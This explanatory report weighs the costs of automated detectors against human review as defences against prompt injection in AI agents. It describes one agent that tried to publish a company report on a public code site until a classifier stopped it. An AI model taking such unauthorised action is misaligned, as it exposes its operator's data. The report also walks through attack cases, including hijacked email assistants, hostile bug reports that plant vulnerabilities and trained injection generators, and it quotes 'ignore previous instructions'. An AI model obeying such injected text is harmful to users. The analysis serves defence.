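# Cost-effectiveness of defences against prompt injection: automated detection compared with manual review

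## Prompt injection and the ways of checking for it

Prompt injection is text that causes a language-model application to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. A language-model application is any program that passes text to a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and uses the reply. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Many of these applications now work as agents, which act through tools such as an email account or a command line. An injection that once produced a bad answer can therefore now set off a chain of actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for developers, has warned of this. Fogel regards the problem as architectural and still unsolved.

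An operator can check for prompt injection by manual review or automated detection. In manual review, a person inspects an input, a proposed action or an output and allows or stops it. In automated detection, a model or program makes the same inspection and flags or blocks suspected attacks. Both methods miss some attacks and hold up some harmless items. Both also cost money for every item they inspect, so the choice between them is partly financial.

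### An example: the email assistant

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the key points of their unread emails. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. When the agent opens the emails, their text enters the same input that holds the user's request. If the model follows the attacker's instruction instead of the request, it uses the email access it already has to find the documents and send them. The attacker needs only the user's email address and doesn't have to break into anything.

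OpenAI has also produced a working attack of this kind, using a language model it trained to find injections against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. In one resulting demonstration, an agent asked to draft an out-of-office reply read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then used the exploit to harden Atlas.

Outside researchers found another prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces. It was a 2025 email to ChatGPT users, written as an ordinary note about staff restructuring. It worked in 50% of tests with one very broad user request, which told the assistant to read the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant. Email assistants have also become a standard test bed. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated one, with contestants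 in the role of the sender.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the application. OWASP's *LLM01*, an older edition of its guidance, gives the example of a customer who tells a company's support chatbot to disregard the operator's instructions and query private data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content the application will read later, such as a web page, email or bug report, and may never use the application. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

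Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it as the act of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Figures from different sources can therefore be compared only after checking which definition each one uses. The distinction also affects the cost of checking, which has to cover only what users type for direct injection but everything the agent reads on their behalf for indirect injection.

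### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

An application normally joins its own instructions and the outside content into one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data and ‖ joins the two. The model splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and predicts the next token. Nothing in this process marks p as a command and d as material to work on.

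Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers now use parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database so that it can never interpret them as commands. David C argues that language models have no place to apply such a fix, because inside the model there is only ever a next token, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.

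Developers label text by its source, such as the user or a tool, but the labels give limited protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that the style of a text mattered more than its label. A command on a web page that sounds like a user ends up in the same region of the model's internal space as real user text. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

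Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. They consider an ideal judge who sees only the model's internal numbers for a piece of text and must say whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

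where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their distributions are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9 the judge is wrong 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap, and at the level of single tokens there always is some, because a word like "write" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. In the deeper layers, where context has changed the numbers, the overlap is something Pant and colleagues assume and do not prove. That is a real gap, since the deeper layers are where a model would have to tell the two apart. A further step in their argument is that finite training cannot guarantee the same behaviour across infinitely many ways of encoding the same content.

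Even if the theorem holds in full, it only rules out a guarantee and does not give an attack success rate. It also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow. In practice, some injections will get through to a model without that separation, and the operator has to decide where to look for them.

### Three places to put a check

**Incoming content.** A check can inspect each email before its text reaches the model. A person doing this would see the message as a mail program displays it, which may not include the attack. An injection does not have to be visible to humans as long as the model parses it (OWASP, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*). In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of injections on the web sat in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments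 and metadata, and that site owners had hidden many of the rest with methods such as tiny or low-contrast type. A reviewer would have to read source code to find these hidden injections.

A detector works on the tokens themselves, so it reads white text on a white background like any other text. Most detectors give one verdict for a whole document, but the one in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) labels every token, so it can remove the injected passage and keep the rest. In Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic runs a probe over files, web pages and other tool results. When something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the agent's input and passes the content on. All such detectors are limited by missing context. OpenAI reports that filters of this type usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring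 email, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

**The proposed action.** Suppose the hostile email has worked and the agent now proposes to forward three attachments to an unfamiliar address. A person gets an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse that one action. Depending on the application, the person may be able to see the recipient and the attachments but not the email that caused the request. The older OWASP guidance recommends approval before an application sends or deletes mail, but warns that a compromised model may hide or alter information before it reaches the user. People who answer many such prompts also stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

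A detector at this point compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. Anthropic has a classifier in Claude Code that uses the session transcript to check each action against a set of criteria before it runs, in place of a human approver. The attacker's wording matters less here than it does on arrival, because a polite email doesn't change the proposed action, which is to send tax documents to a stranger.

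A check can also inspect the application's final output. A person reviewing it sees text from a language model, which reads well whether or not something has gone wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) gives the example of a translation task in which one product review contains a planted instruction. The model may carry out the instruction, translate it like any other sentence, or drop it. If it drops the instruction, the attack has failed but the translation is incomplete, and a reader who does not compare it with the original is unlikely to notice.

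A detector can make that sort of comparison automatically. According to OpenAI, its Safe Url mechanism detects when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. It is designed to catch leaks, so it would miss a dishonest product recommendation. Actions and outputs are hard to separate in an agent anyway, since sending an email is both.

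The number of items to check differs a good deal between these points. When an assistant reads 200 emails to write one summary, there are 200 incoming items, perhaps no actions that need approval, and one output.

### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and prevalence

Three numbers describe how a check performs, and they apply equally to a person and to a detector. Prevalence is the share of all checked items that are attacks. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the check lets through, also known as the false-negative rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the check flags. Suppose a check inspects 1,000 emails, 10 of which are attacks, with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

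| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless emails | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All emails | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 1%, or 10 attacks in 1,000 emails. The check catches 8 of the 10 attacks, but it raises 107 flags, and someone has to deal with the 99 false ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a check that never flagged anything would miss every attack and still be right about 990 emails, while this check is right about 899.

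When attacks are rarer, a smaller share of flags are real attacks, even if the check stays the same. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. At that prevalence, for every million pages, the check in the table would catch six or seven attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms.

Their own search had a far lower false-alarm rate. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, found them on 20,350 pages, and reviewed all the matches in a partly manual procedure. The review ruled out 10,674 pages, which included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That is about 9 false alarms per million harmless pages, yet more than half of the flagged pages were harmless. Google had the same problem in a 2026 scan of the web, so it matched phrases first, then classified the matches with its Gemini model, and then had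 people review what remained.

Neither scan gives a miss rate, because nobody reviewed the pages that matched no phrase. The true rate of injections on the pages searched is therefore at least 8 in a million. This figure includes injections of every kind, even requests for AI crawlers to keep out, and Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data. A company whose staff receive targeted email could face a very different rate and would have to measure its own.

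### What the decision needs

Four quantities determine whether a check is worth its price:

- the attacker's cost, which influences how many attempts arrive
- the cost of checking one item, in staff time or computing fees
- the errors of the check, meaning its miss rate and its false-alarm rate
- the loss from a successful attack

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) gives widely different costs for attacking, screening and running an agent that reads bug reports and repairs the software. The attacker submits reports designed to make the agent introduce a flaw. Writing one hostile report cost about $0.0003. The most effective screening of incoming reports cost around $0.001 per report and still failed to block most attacks, and each run of the repair agent cost $0.87 on average. Screening therefore costs very little compared with running the agent, but a check with a high miss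 rate leaves most of the loss from attacks in place.

The loss, which is separate from the 87 cents of wasted computing, is usually the hardest of the four to estimate. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an assistant that can only summarise mail, that might be a misleading summary. For one that can also send mail, it is a stranger getting the whole mailbox.

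### Hostile text and dangerous actions

The evidence on errors comes from two kinds of study, and their results are not interchangeable. In the first, researchers plant hostile text and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. In the second, they show a reviewer or detector a dangerous action and count how often it gets through, whatever led the agent to propose it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains an example of each, though the company is describing its own product.

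In the study of actions, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. No email or web page was designed to mislead the agent. The study therefore measured the miss rate for dangerous commands, not for prompt injection.

In the study of text, the outside firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with Anthropic's probe and classifier switched on. With those safeguards off, Anthropic's latest models still had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%. Because the models resisted nearly every attack without the detectors, the result does not show that the detectors have a miss rate of zero.

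Agents also take dangerous actions when no attacker is present. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until the classifier stopped it. The hidden line in the applicant's CV leads only to an undeserved interview, so a check on commands would never catch it. The forwarded tax documents involve both hostile text and a dangerous action. A study of approval prompts covers that case only from the point when the agent asks to send the message, while a study of planted text covers everything from the email's arrival to the loss but cannot by itself show which safeguard changed the outcome.

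## Estimating what an attack costs the attacker

Published prices for a prompt injection run from less than a hundredth of a cent to about $35, mostly because researchers count different things. The cost of writing an attack is the price of producing its text, usually a language model's fees. The cost of an attempt adds whatever it takes to put that text in front of an agent, such as an account to post from. The cost of a success is everything the attacker spends, failures included, divided by the number of attacks that work. If an attacker spends F on developing an attack and then makes n attempts at a cost of c each, and a share p of them succeed, then

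cost per success = (F + n × c) ÷ (n × p)

If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent and one in a thousand succeeds, the attacker pays $1 per success, even if developing the text was free.

### 51 hostile bug reports

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Piotr Przymus, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito estimate what an attack costs both the attacker and the defender. They targeted automated program repair, in which an agent reads a bug report, tries to reproduce the fault, writes a patch and opens a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse). Anyone with an account can file a bug report on most open-source projects.

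The researchers worked on private copies of five well-known Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn. They wrote the hostile reports with Devstral, an open-weight model that runs on a consumer graphics card, so no provider's filter could block them. For three of their five tactics, a script first gathered code from the project to make the report fit. The repair agent was SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a combination that led a public leaderboard in May 2025.

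| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Reports | Succeeded | Caught by best filter | Caught by filter or assisted review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated work | A pointless addition, such as a file of the digits of pi in words | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | A plausible but useless change that takes up computing and reviewers' time | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Test-system exploit | Test code that leaks secrets or runs remote commands | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
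| Planted vulnerability | Insecure code in the project itself | 14 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Reverted fix | Removal of an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | | 51 | 46 | 24 | 35 |

The agent wrote a patch for every report. A security researcher and a penetration tester read the patches and judged that 46 of them, or 90%, did what the attacker wanted. The agent had no check in front of it, and nobody merged the patches into a real project. The test covered one agent on a model from May 2025, and Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models are far lower, so the 90% shouldn't be applied to a current system without a new test.

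### What the checks caught

Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on the incoming reports. Meta's PromptGuard models caught 3 of the 51, its LlamaGuard models none, and IBM's Granite Guardian 5. The best filter was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, given a short prompt to check whether anything in the report looked suspicious. It caught 24, or 47%.

The researchers also checked the finished patches. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of vulnerability, flagged none of them. GitHub Copilot, which can review code with a language model, left a comment with some security hint on 30. Together, o4-mini and Copilot covered 35 of the 51 attacks, or 69%. (The paper's text credits 24 catches to the filter and 9 to Copilot, which makes 33, but its breakdown by tactic adds up to 35.)

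The count of 35 is generous, because a Copilot comment stops an attack only if a person reads it and concludes that the patch is hostile. Copilot showed only one security comment with high confidence. It made low-confidence security comments on 17 patches, and a reviewer has to open those by hand. The study didn't measure how often a busy maintainer would open them.

Nine of the 16 reports that passed both checks only wasted time and computing. The other seven aimed to make the project less secure.

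To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the filters on 100 existing reports from the Requests project. The o4-mini filter flagged 3. The same prompt on GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, flagged 34 and caught only 12 of the 51 attacks, so it was worse on both counts. Making o4-mini answer in a fixed format reduced its false alarms to 1, but also reduced the number of attacks it caught to 18. The sample is small and comes from one project, and 3 flags in 100 are consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8%.

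### The three prices and what they omit

Writing one hostile report cost about $0.0003 on average, checking one with o4-mini cost $0.0027, and running the repair agent on one cost $0.87. The paper's summary rounds the checking cost to the nearest power of ten, $0.001. Checking a report with GPT-4.1-mini instead cost $0.0010.

The paper's figures for the cost of writing the reports are slightly inconsistent. The total of $0.0133 and the mean of $0.000295 per report imply about 45 reports, not 51. The difference is less than a fifth of a cent and doesn't affect any conclusion.

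A bigger problem is that the $0.0003 estimate covers only token fees, based on list prices for a model the researchers could run themselves. It excludes the hours three researchers spent devising the tactics, the manual selection of vulnerable code to plant, and the accounts a real attacker would need. The paper mentions markets for fake identities but doesn't give a price. If an account cost $1 and lasted for one attempt, it would cost more than 3,000 times as much as the text.

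The study gives no price for human review, although the researchers recommend it and found that a careful human reader could stop most of the reports. This is probably the largest omission on the defender's side. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, one minute of a developer's time costs $1, which is more than a run of the agent and about 370 times the price of an o4-mini check.

### Do the costs favour the attacker?

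In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, checking a report costs about nine times as much as writing one, and running the agent costs almost 3,000 times as much. The paper concludes that this imbalance "structurally favors attackers". The ratios are correct, but they compare one hostile report with one check and leave out the cost of checking harmless reports, which a defender also has to do.

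Suppose a project receives 10,000 bug reports and ten of them are hostile. The attacker pays about a third of a cent for the text. The project pays $27 to check all the reports with o4-mini, so on filtering alone it spends about 9,000 times as much as the attacker, a much worse ratio for the defender than the paper's figure. At the study's error rates, the filter would catch four or five of the ten attacks and flag about 300 honest reports.

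Even so, $27 is a small sum for a project of this size. Running the agent on all 10,000 reports would cost $8,700, but only $8.70 of that would go on the ten attacks. The rest would go on honest reports, for which the project gets repairs in return. The 300 false alarms are a bigger burden than the fees, because at a minute each they would take five hours of somebody's time. Switching to GPT-4.1-mini would save $17 in fees but add about 3,100 false alarms, so it would only make sense if dismissing each one cost about half a cent or less.

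Whether the cost imbalance matters to an attacker depends on their goal. The paper's argument works for noise attacks, which aim to run up the defender's costs. One dollar buys about 3,400 hostile reports, and running the agent on all of them would cost nearly $3,000. A project can limit this expense by capping the agent's daily budget or accepting reports only from known contributors, though a cap also lets noise crowd out honest reports.

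An attacker who wants a vulnerability in the code doesn't benefit from the defender's spending, so an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. With no filter, the text for the study's 46 successes cost about $0.0003 per success. The o4-mini filter missed 27 reports, at least 22 of which had succeeded, so the cost per success would rise to roughly $0.0006. If a reviewer also acted correctly on every Copilot comment, between 13 and 16 successes would remain, at about $0.001 each.

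A price of a tenth of a cent would not deter an attacker who expects to gain even a dollar. The checks are useful instead because they cut the number of successful attacks from 46 to 16 or fewer. Their value therefore has to come from the losses they prevent, which a break-even calculation compares with their cost.

### The cost of finding an attack that works

The bug-report study used each text once. Against a model with better defences, an attacker usually has to try many versions before one works, and this search costs far more than the writing. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of the search in dollars.

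SecPO trains a model to ignore instructions in text that the application has marked as untrusted. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, gives the model an input containing an injection and trains it to prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the injection. To preserve the model's general abilities, Meta-SecAlign also keeps the model's responses close to the original model's responses to the same input. This works against the training, because the original model tends to follow injections. SecPO instead keeps the responses close to the original model's responses to the input without the injection. Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks, which another model found by making up to 240 attempts per example.

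They tested the result on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed injections and built on the best ones until one succeeded or it had tried 800. Each try, or query, was a complete run of the agent.

| Target | Tasks broken, of 80 | Mean queries per success | Mean cost, successful searches only | Estimated cost per success, failures included |
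|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | 26 | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 | $2.68 | $6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 | $340 |

The paper's main comparison is between the two defended versions of Qwen. SecPO raised the mean cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the mean number of queries from 109 to 227. These averages exclude failed searches. With SecPO, 73 of the 80 searches failed, and these were presumably the most expensive, because a search that finds nothing continues to the limit.

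The last column of the table roughly corrects for failed searches, assuming that each used all 800 queries at the same average price per query as the successful ones. On that basis, a success against SecPO cost about $1,300, around 75 times as much as one against Meta-SecAlign. The paper's own figures give a factor of six, so the published averages make SecPO look weaker than it was.

A sensible attacker would stop early rather than spend $1,300, however. The median successful search against SecPO took 96 queries, so four of the seven had succeeded by then. An attacker who gave up on every task after 96 queries would have spent about $1,200 on all 80 tasks and broken four, at about $300 each. GPT-5.5 looks weaker by this measure, because five of its nine successes came within 29 queries and stopping there would have cost about $25 per success.

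The price also depends heavily on which models the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues released a version of the search that runs on two cheaper models, and they estimate that all 80 tasks would cost under $200 even if every search ran to 800 queries. That is about a third of a cent per query, compared with 15 cents in the SecPO test. If the cheaper search also broke seven tasks, each success would cost less than $29, but the paper's AgentDojo results come from the expensive version, so it is unknown whether the cheaper one would break that many. With only seven successes, one or two long searches could also change the average cost a lot, and the median was only $13.20.

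The attacker in this test could run hundreds of trials against the defended model and see each result, and also knew the user's request and the surrounding data. The prices apply less well to attackers without that access and knowledge. An attacker can rehearse like this in private against an open-weight model, but may get only one try and no feedback against a company's internal assistant.

Some AI developers also try to limit who can run such a search. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help construct attacks, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not. Refusals may keep attackers from using the strongest models, but they don't make attacks expensive if attackers can use cheap models that comply.

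### Paying once for many attacks

The AgentDojo search started from scratch on every task, so the attacker paid for a new search each time. An attacker can instead pay once to develop a method and use it on many targets, which makes F large and c small in the formula above.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections. The model writes an attack, the target responds, and training makes successful kinds of text more likely. Against a strong defence, nearly every attack fails at first, and a model trained in the ordinary way tends to settle on a few phrasings that happened to work and stop trying others. *PISmith* counters this by rewarding variety while successes are rare and giving extra weight to the successes that occur.

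The test covered 1,700 cases from PIArena, a platform for evaluating prompt injection, with an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model as the target. Yin and colleagues counted queries to the target and compared PISmith with three methods that search afresh on each case:

| Method | Queries for training | Queries per case | Total queries | Average success rate of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
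| PAIR | 0 | 43.8 | 74,460 | 16% |
| TAP | 0 | 48.3 | 82,110 | 11% |
| Strategy search | 0 | 114.2 | 194,140 | 21% |
| PISmith | 15,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 87% |

With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded in almost every case. Its 15,000 training queries matter less as the number of targets grows. Against 50 targets, PAIR would need about 2,200 queries and break eight of them, or roughly 270 queries per success. PISmith would need 15,500 queries and break nearly all 50, or about 310 per success. Across all 1,700 cases, PISmith's figure falls to 19, while PAIR's stays at about 270.

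These counts don't convert directly into dollars, and they exclude the computing needed to train the attack model. PISmith's training transferred well from 100 examples in one dataset to twelve other datasets, but all of these tests used the same defended model. An attacker who meets a new defence may have to pay for training again and get fewer successful attacks from it.

Chen and colleagues trained a new PISmith attacker against each of their own models. Within ten attempts, the attack succeeded in 94.0% of 1,024 cases on Qwen with Meta-SecAlign and 1.8% on Qwen with SecPO. Including 15,000 training queries for each model, it took about 26 queries per successful case with Meta-SecAlign and about 1,400 with SecPO.

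The lowest prices in the literature cover only the last step, writing the attack. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, August 2026) reports generating attacks for less than $0.0001 each. Its system first turns earlier attempts, both successful and failed, into written advice. A language model then uses the advice to write a single attack for each new target, without feedback or retries. Average success rates ranged from 49% to 83% across two benchmarks and three target models, so the generation price alone implies a cost of at most about $0.0002 per success.

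That figure leaves out the cost of learning, which used 1,600 training cases on one benchmark and 480 on the other, plus further runs to choose between strategies. If each run cost one cent, the 1,600 cases would cost $16, enough to write at least 160,000 attacks. The targets were also only lightly protected, by either markers around outside text or a written warning to the model. These results give no evidence that a model trained with SecPO would be as cheap to attack successfully.

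Advice learned against the markers also worked against the warning, though less well than advice learned against the warning itself. It achieved 72.5% compared with 76.0% on one benchmark, and 68.3% compared with 83.3% on the other, where the agent's tools really ran.

A finished attack can also be copied, and a single web page can reach many agents without any copying. Suppose an attacker spends $1,300 to find one text that works and puts it in front of 10,000 agents, at almost no cost per copy. If it works on 1% of them, each success costs $13. The 1% is an assumption and could be far too high, because a text tuned to one request may fail on the next. Even so, the cost of finding an attack is a poor guide to the cost of each success when the attack is reused.

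Reuse has a limit, since a provider that finds the text can block it, and the attacker then has to develop another. How soon that happens depends partly on whether victims notice. In a separate benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that in 75 of 140 successful attacks on their defended model, the agent also completed the user's task, which would leave a user little reason to investigate.

Defenders can spread fixed costs in the same way. Training the first SecPO model, which has 8 billion parameters, took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks from that run to train the larger Qwen model in 7 hours on eight chips. Once a model is trained, the protection adds no separate charge per email or web page. The bug-report study's cost comparison covers only defences with a per-item charge, so it leaves out defences of this kind.

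### How many attacks are out there

So far, both the scan by Khodayari and colleagues and Google's April 2026 scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, have found relatively few attacks on the public web. The price of writing attacks can't be what keeps the number down, because the text for all 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed would have cost less than $3 at the bug-report study's price.

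This may be because attacks on random visitors' agents pay badly, or because attackers prefer email and issue trackers, which a web crawl doesn't cover. The scans' phrase searches may also miss the better attacks. Attacks that beat SecPO often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one, the agent read in a project's README file that it had to create and run an extra piece of code for the tests to pass. A search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss it.

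Page counts are also a poor measure of attempts, because a hostile page could produce thousands of attempts if it is on a popular site and none if no agent reads it.

Outside the web crawls, the evidence consists mostly of individual incidents. Chen and colleagues cite one from February 2026 involving Cline, a coding tool. An attacker opened a GitHub issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. The title was a single line, so it probably cost very little to write. Such incidents show that these attacks happen, but nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost from them without knowing how many similar attempts failed.

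### What attackers gain

None of the four papers measures what a successful injection earns the attacker, and they all count an attack as successful well before it could make a profit. In the bug-report study, an attack succeeded when the agent wrote a bad patch. To make money from it, the attacker would still need a maintainer to accept the patch, the project to release it and users to install it, and would then have to exploit the flaw before anyone found it. If each of those four steps had a one in ten chance of success, a figure invented for illustration, only one patch in 10,000 would make money, and a text cost of $0.0003 per patch would become about $3 per profitable attack. That is still cheap, but the time spent on exploitation would probably cost much more than the text.

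The attacker's gain can also be very different from the victim's loss. Stolen tax documents might sell for a few dollars but cause their owner months of trouble. An operator who estimates attackers' interest from its own possible losses could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

For budgeting, it is safer to assume that the text of an attack is free and to consider what else limits the number of attempts. An attacker can make almost unlimited attempts against an assistant that reads email from anyone, but must first take over an account if the assistant reads only messages from approved senders. The operator can also have someone look for attacks in a sample of what its own agent reads, which gives a better estimate of how common attacks are than any of the prices above.

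## Estimating what human review costs and how much it can handle

The cost of manual review depends on the price of a reviewer's time and on how long each item takes:

cost per review = hourly cost × minutes per item ÷ 60

At $60 an hour, a one-minute review costs $1 and a five-minute review costs $5. The number of reviewers an operator needs is

reviewers = items per day × minutes per item ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

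A reviewer on an eight-hour shift might spend six hours, or 360 minutes, reviewing items. A thousand items a day would then take about three reviewers if each item takes one minute, or 14 if each takes five minutes.

### What an hour costs

The assumed $60 an hour is close to the median pay of US security analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts that median at $62.11 an hour, or $129,180 a year, in May 2025. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $75,090 and the highest-paid tenth more than $199,850.

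Pay is only part of the cost. If benefits, taxes and equipment add 40% to pay, and the analyst reviews items for six of every eight paid hours, a minute of review costs $1.93 instead of $1.04. Both adjustments are assumptions, and an operator should replace them with its own figures.

Content moderators, who check posts and images against a platform's rules, might do some of the work for less. There seems to be no official US wage figure for them, so the median wage for all US workers, $50,980 a year or about $24.50 an hour, is a rough substitute.

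Outsourced review is far cheaper. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business services, *Human Review Services by Objectways Technologies* offers reviewers at $6 an hour, billed in ten-second increments. *Human Review Services by iMerit* charges $6.48 an hour.

| Reviewer | Per hour | One minute | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security analyst, median pay | $62.11 | $1.04 | $5.18 | $10.35 |
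| US worker, median pay | $24.51 | $0.41 | $2.04 | $4.09 |
| iMerit | $6.48 | $0.11 | $0.54 | $1.08 |
| Objectways | $6.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI*, which passes items to human reviewers, costs $0.03 an item for the first 100,000 a month and $0.02 after that, plus the reviewers' pay. In one of its worked examples, three crowd workers check each of 200,000 pages for 1.2 cents apiece, for a total of $12,200, or about 6 cents a page. At that rate, a worker would have to check a page every seven seconds to earn even $6 an hour. That may be enough time to check a field on a form, as in the example, but not to read an email carefully. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* allows payments of up to $1.20 per task, which would pay for 12 minutes of work at $6 an hour.

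The cheapest reviewers don't suit every check. A contractor may notice that an email looks odd but miss that the test code requested in a bug report would leak passwords. The operator also has to let the contractor read the emails, which some companies can't do.

### How long a review takes

Researchers don't seem to have timed people checking for prompt injection. The nearest measurements come from security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts from a company's monitoring software.

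Even in these centres, the figures for review effort are weak. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of using language models there, notes that there is no standard way to measure effort and that most industry estimates measure elapsed time rather than time worked. Based on practitioners' experience, it assumes that a low-severity alert takes ten minutes: two to sort, five to analyse and three to write up.

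*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports measured times for three analysts who closed 100 tickets between them with the help of an AI assistant. Their median times per ticket were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including any interruptions. The only figures for work without the assistant are the analysts' own estimates, which ran from 8 to 20 minutes for ordinary tickets and up to an hour for a novel one. These estimates may be unreliable, because the slowest analyst put a routine manual ticket at 8 minutes but also said that the assistant saved 10 minutes per ticket, which can't be true of routine tickets.

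In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, which costs $10 to $21 at the median wage. Even after automatic filtering, the security centre in that paper had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. Investigating 300 a day at 15 minutes each would occupy 12 or 13 analysts.

*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives a much shorter time, typically one to five minutes per alert, for teams that often receive thousands of alerts a day. This is the time available for each alert, and a proper investigation may take longer.

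An alert most resembles an email that a detector has already flagged, because someone has to investigate what happened. An unflagged email should take less time, and an approval prompt may take only seconds. At the median analyst's wage, a ten-second approval costs 17 cents, so 50 prompts a day cost $8.60 per user. This cost is easy to overlook because the prompts take up the user's working time and don't appear in a security budget.

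### People and models reviewing the same videos

Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared the cost of human and model review on the same 1,500 videos. The task was content moderation, not prompt injection detection. Reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video and decided whether it contained material that some advertisers avoid, such as drugs or military conflict. The researchers work for Zefr, a company in this business.

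Professional reviewers cost $974, or 65 cents a video. The six models cost between $25 and $459, or 1.7 to 31 cents a video, but all of them made more mistakes than the reviewers. GPT-4o-mini cost 97% less than the reviewers. GPT-4o and a Llama model on rented hardware cost a little less than half as much as the reviewers and were no more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

Models probably have a larger price advantage over human reviewers on text than on video, because images accounted for about $23 of GPT-4o-mini's $25 cost, and most emails and bug reports contain few images. The human cost is harder to apply to text, since Levi and colleagues calculated it by multiplying review time by an hourly rate but published neither. If each video took one minute to review, the rate was about $39 an hour.

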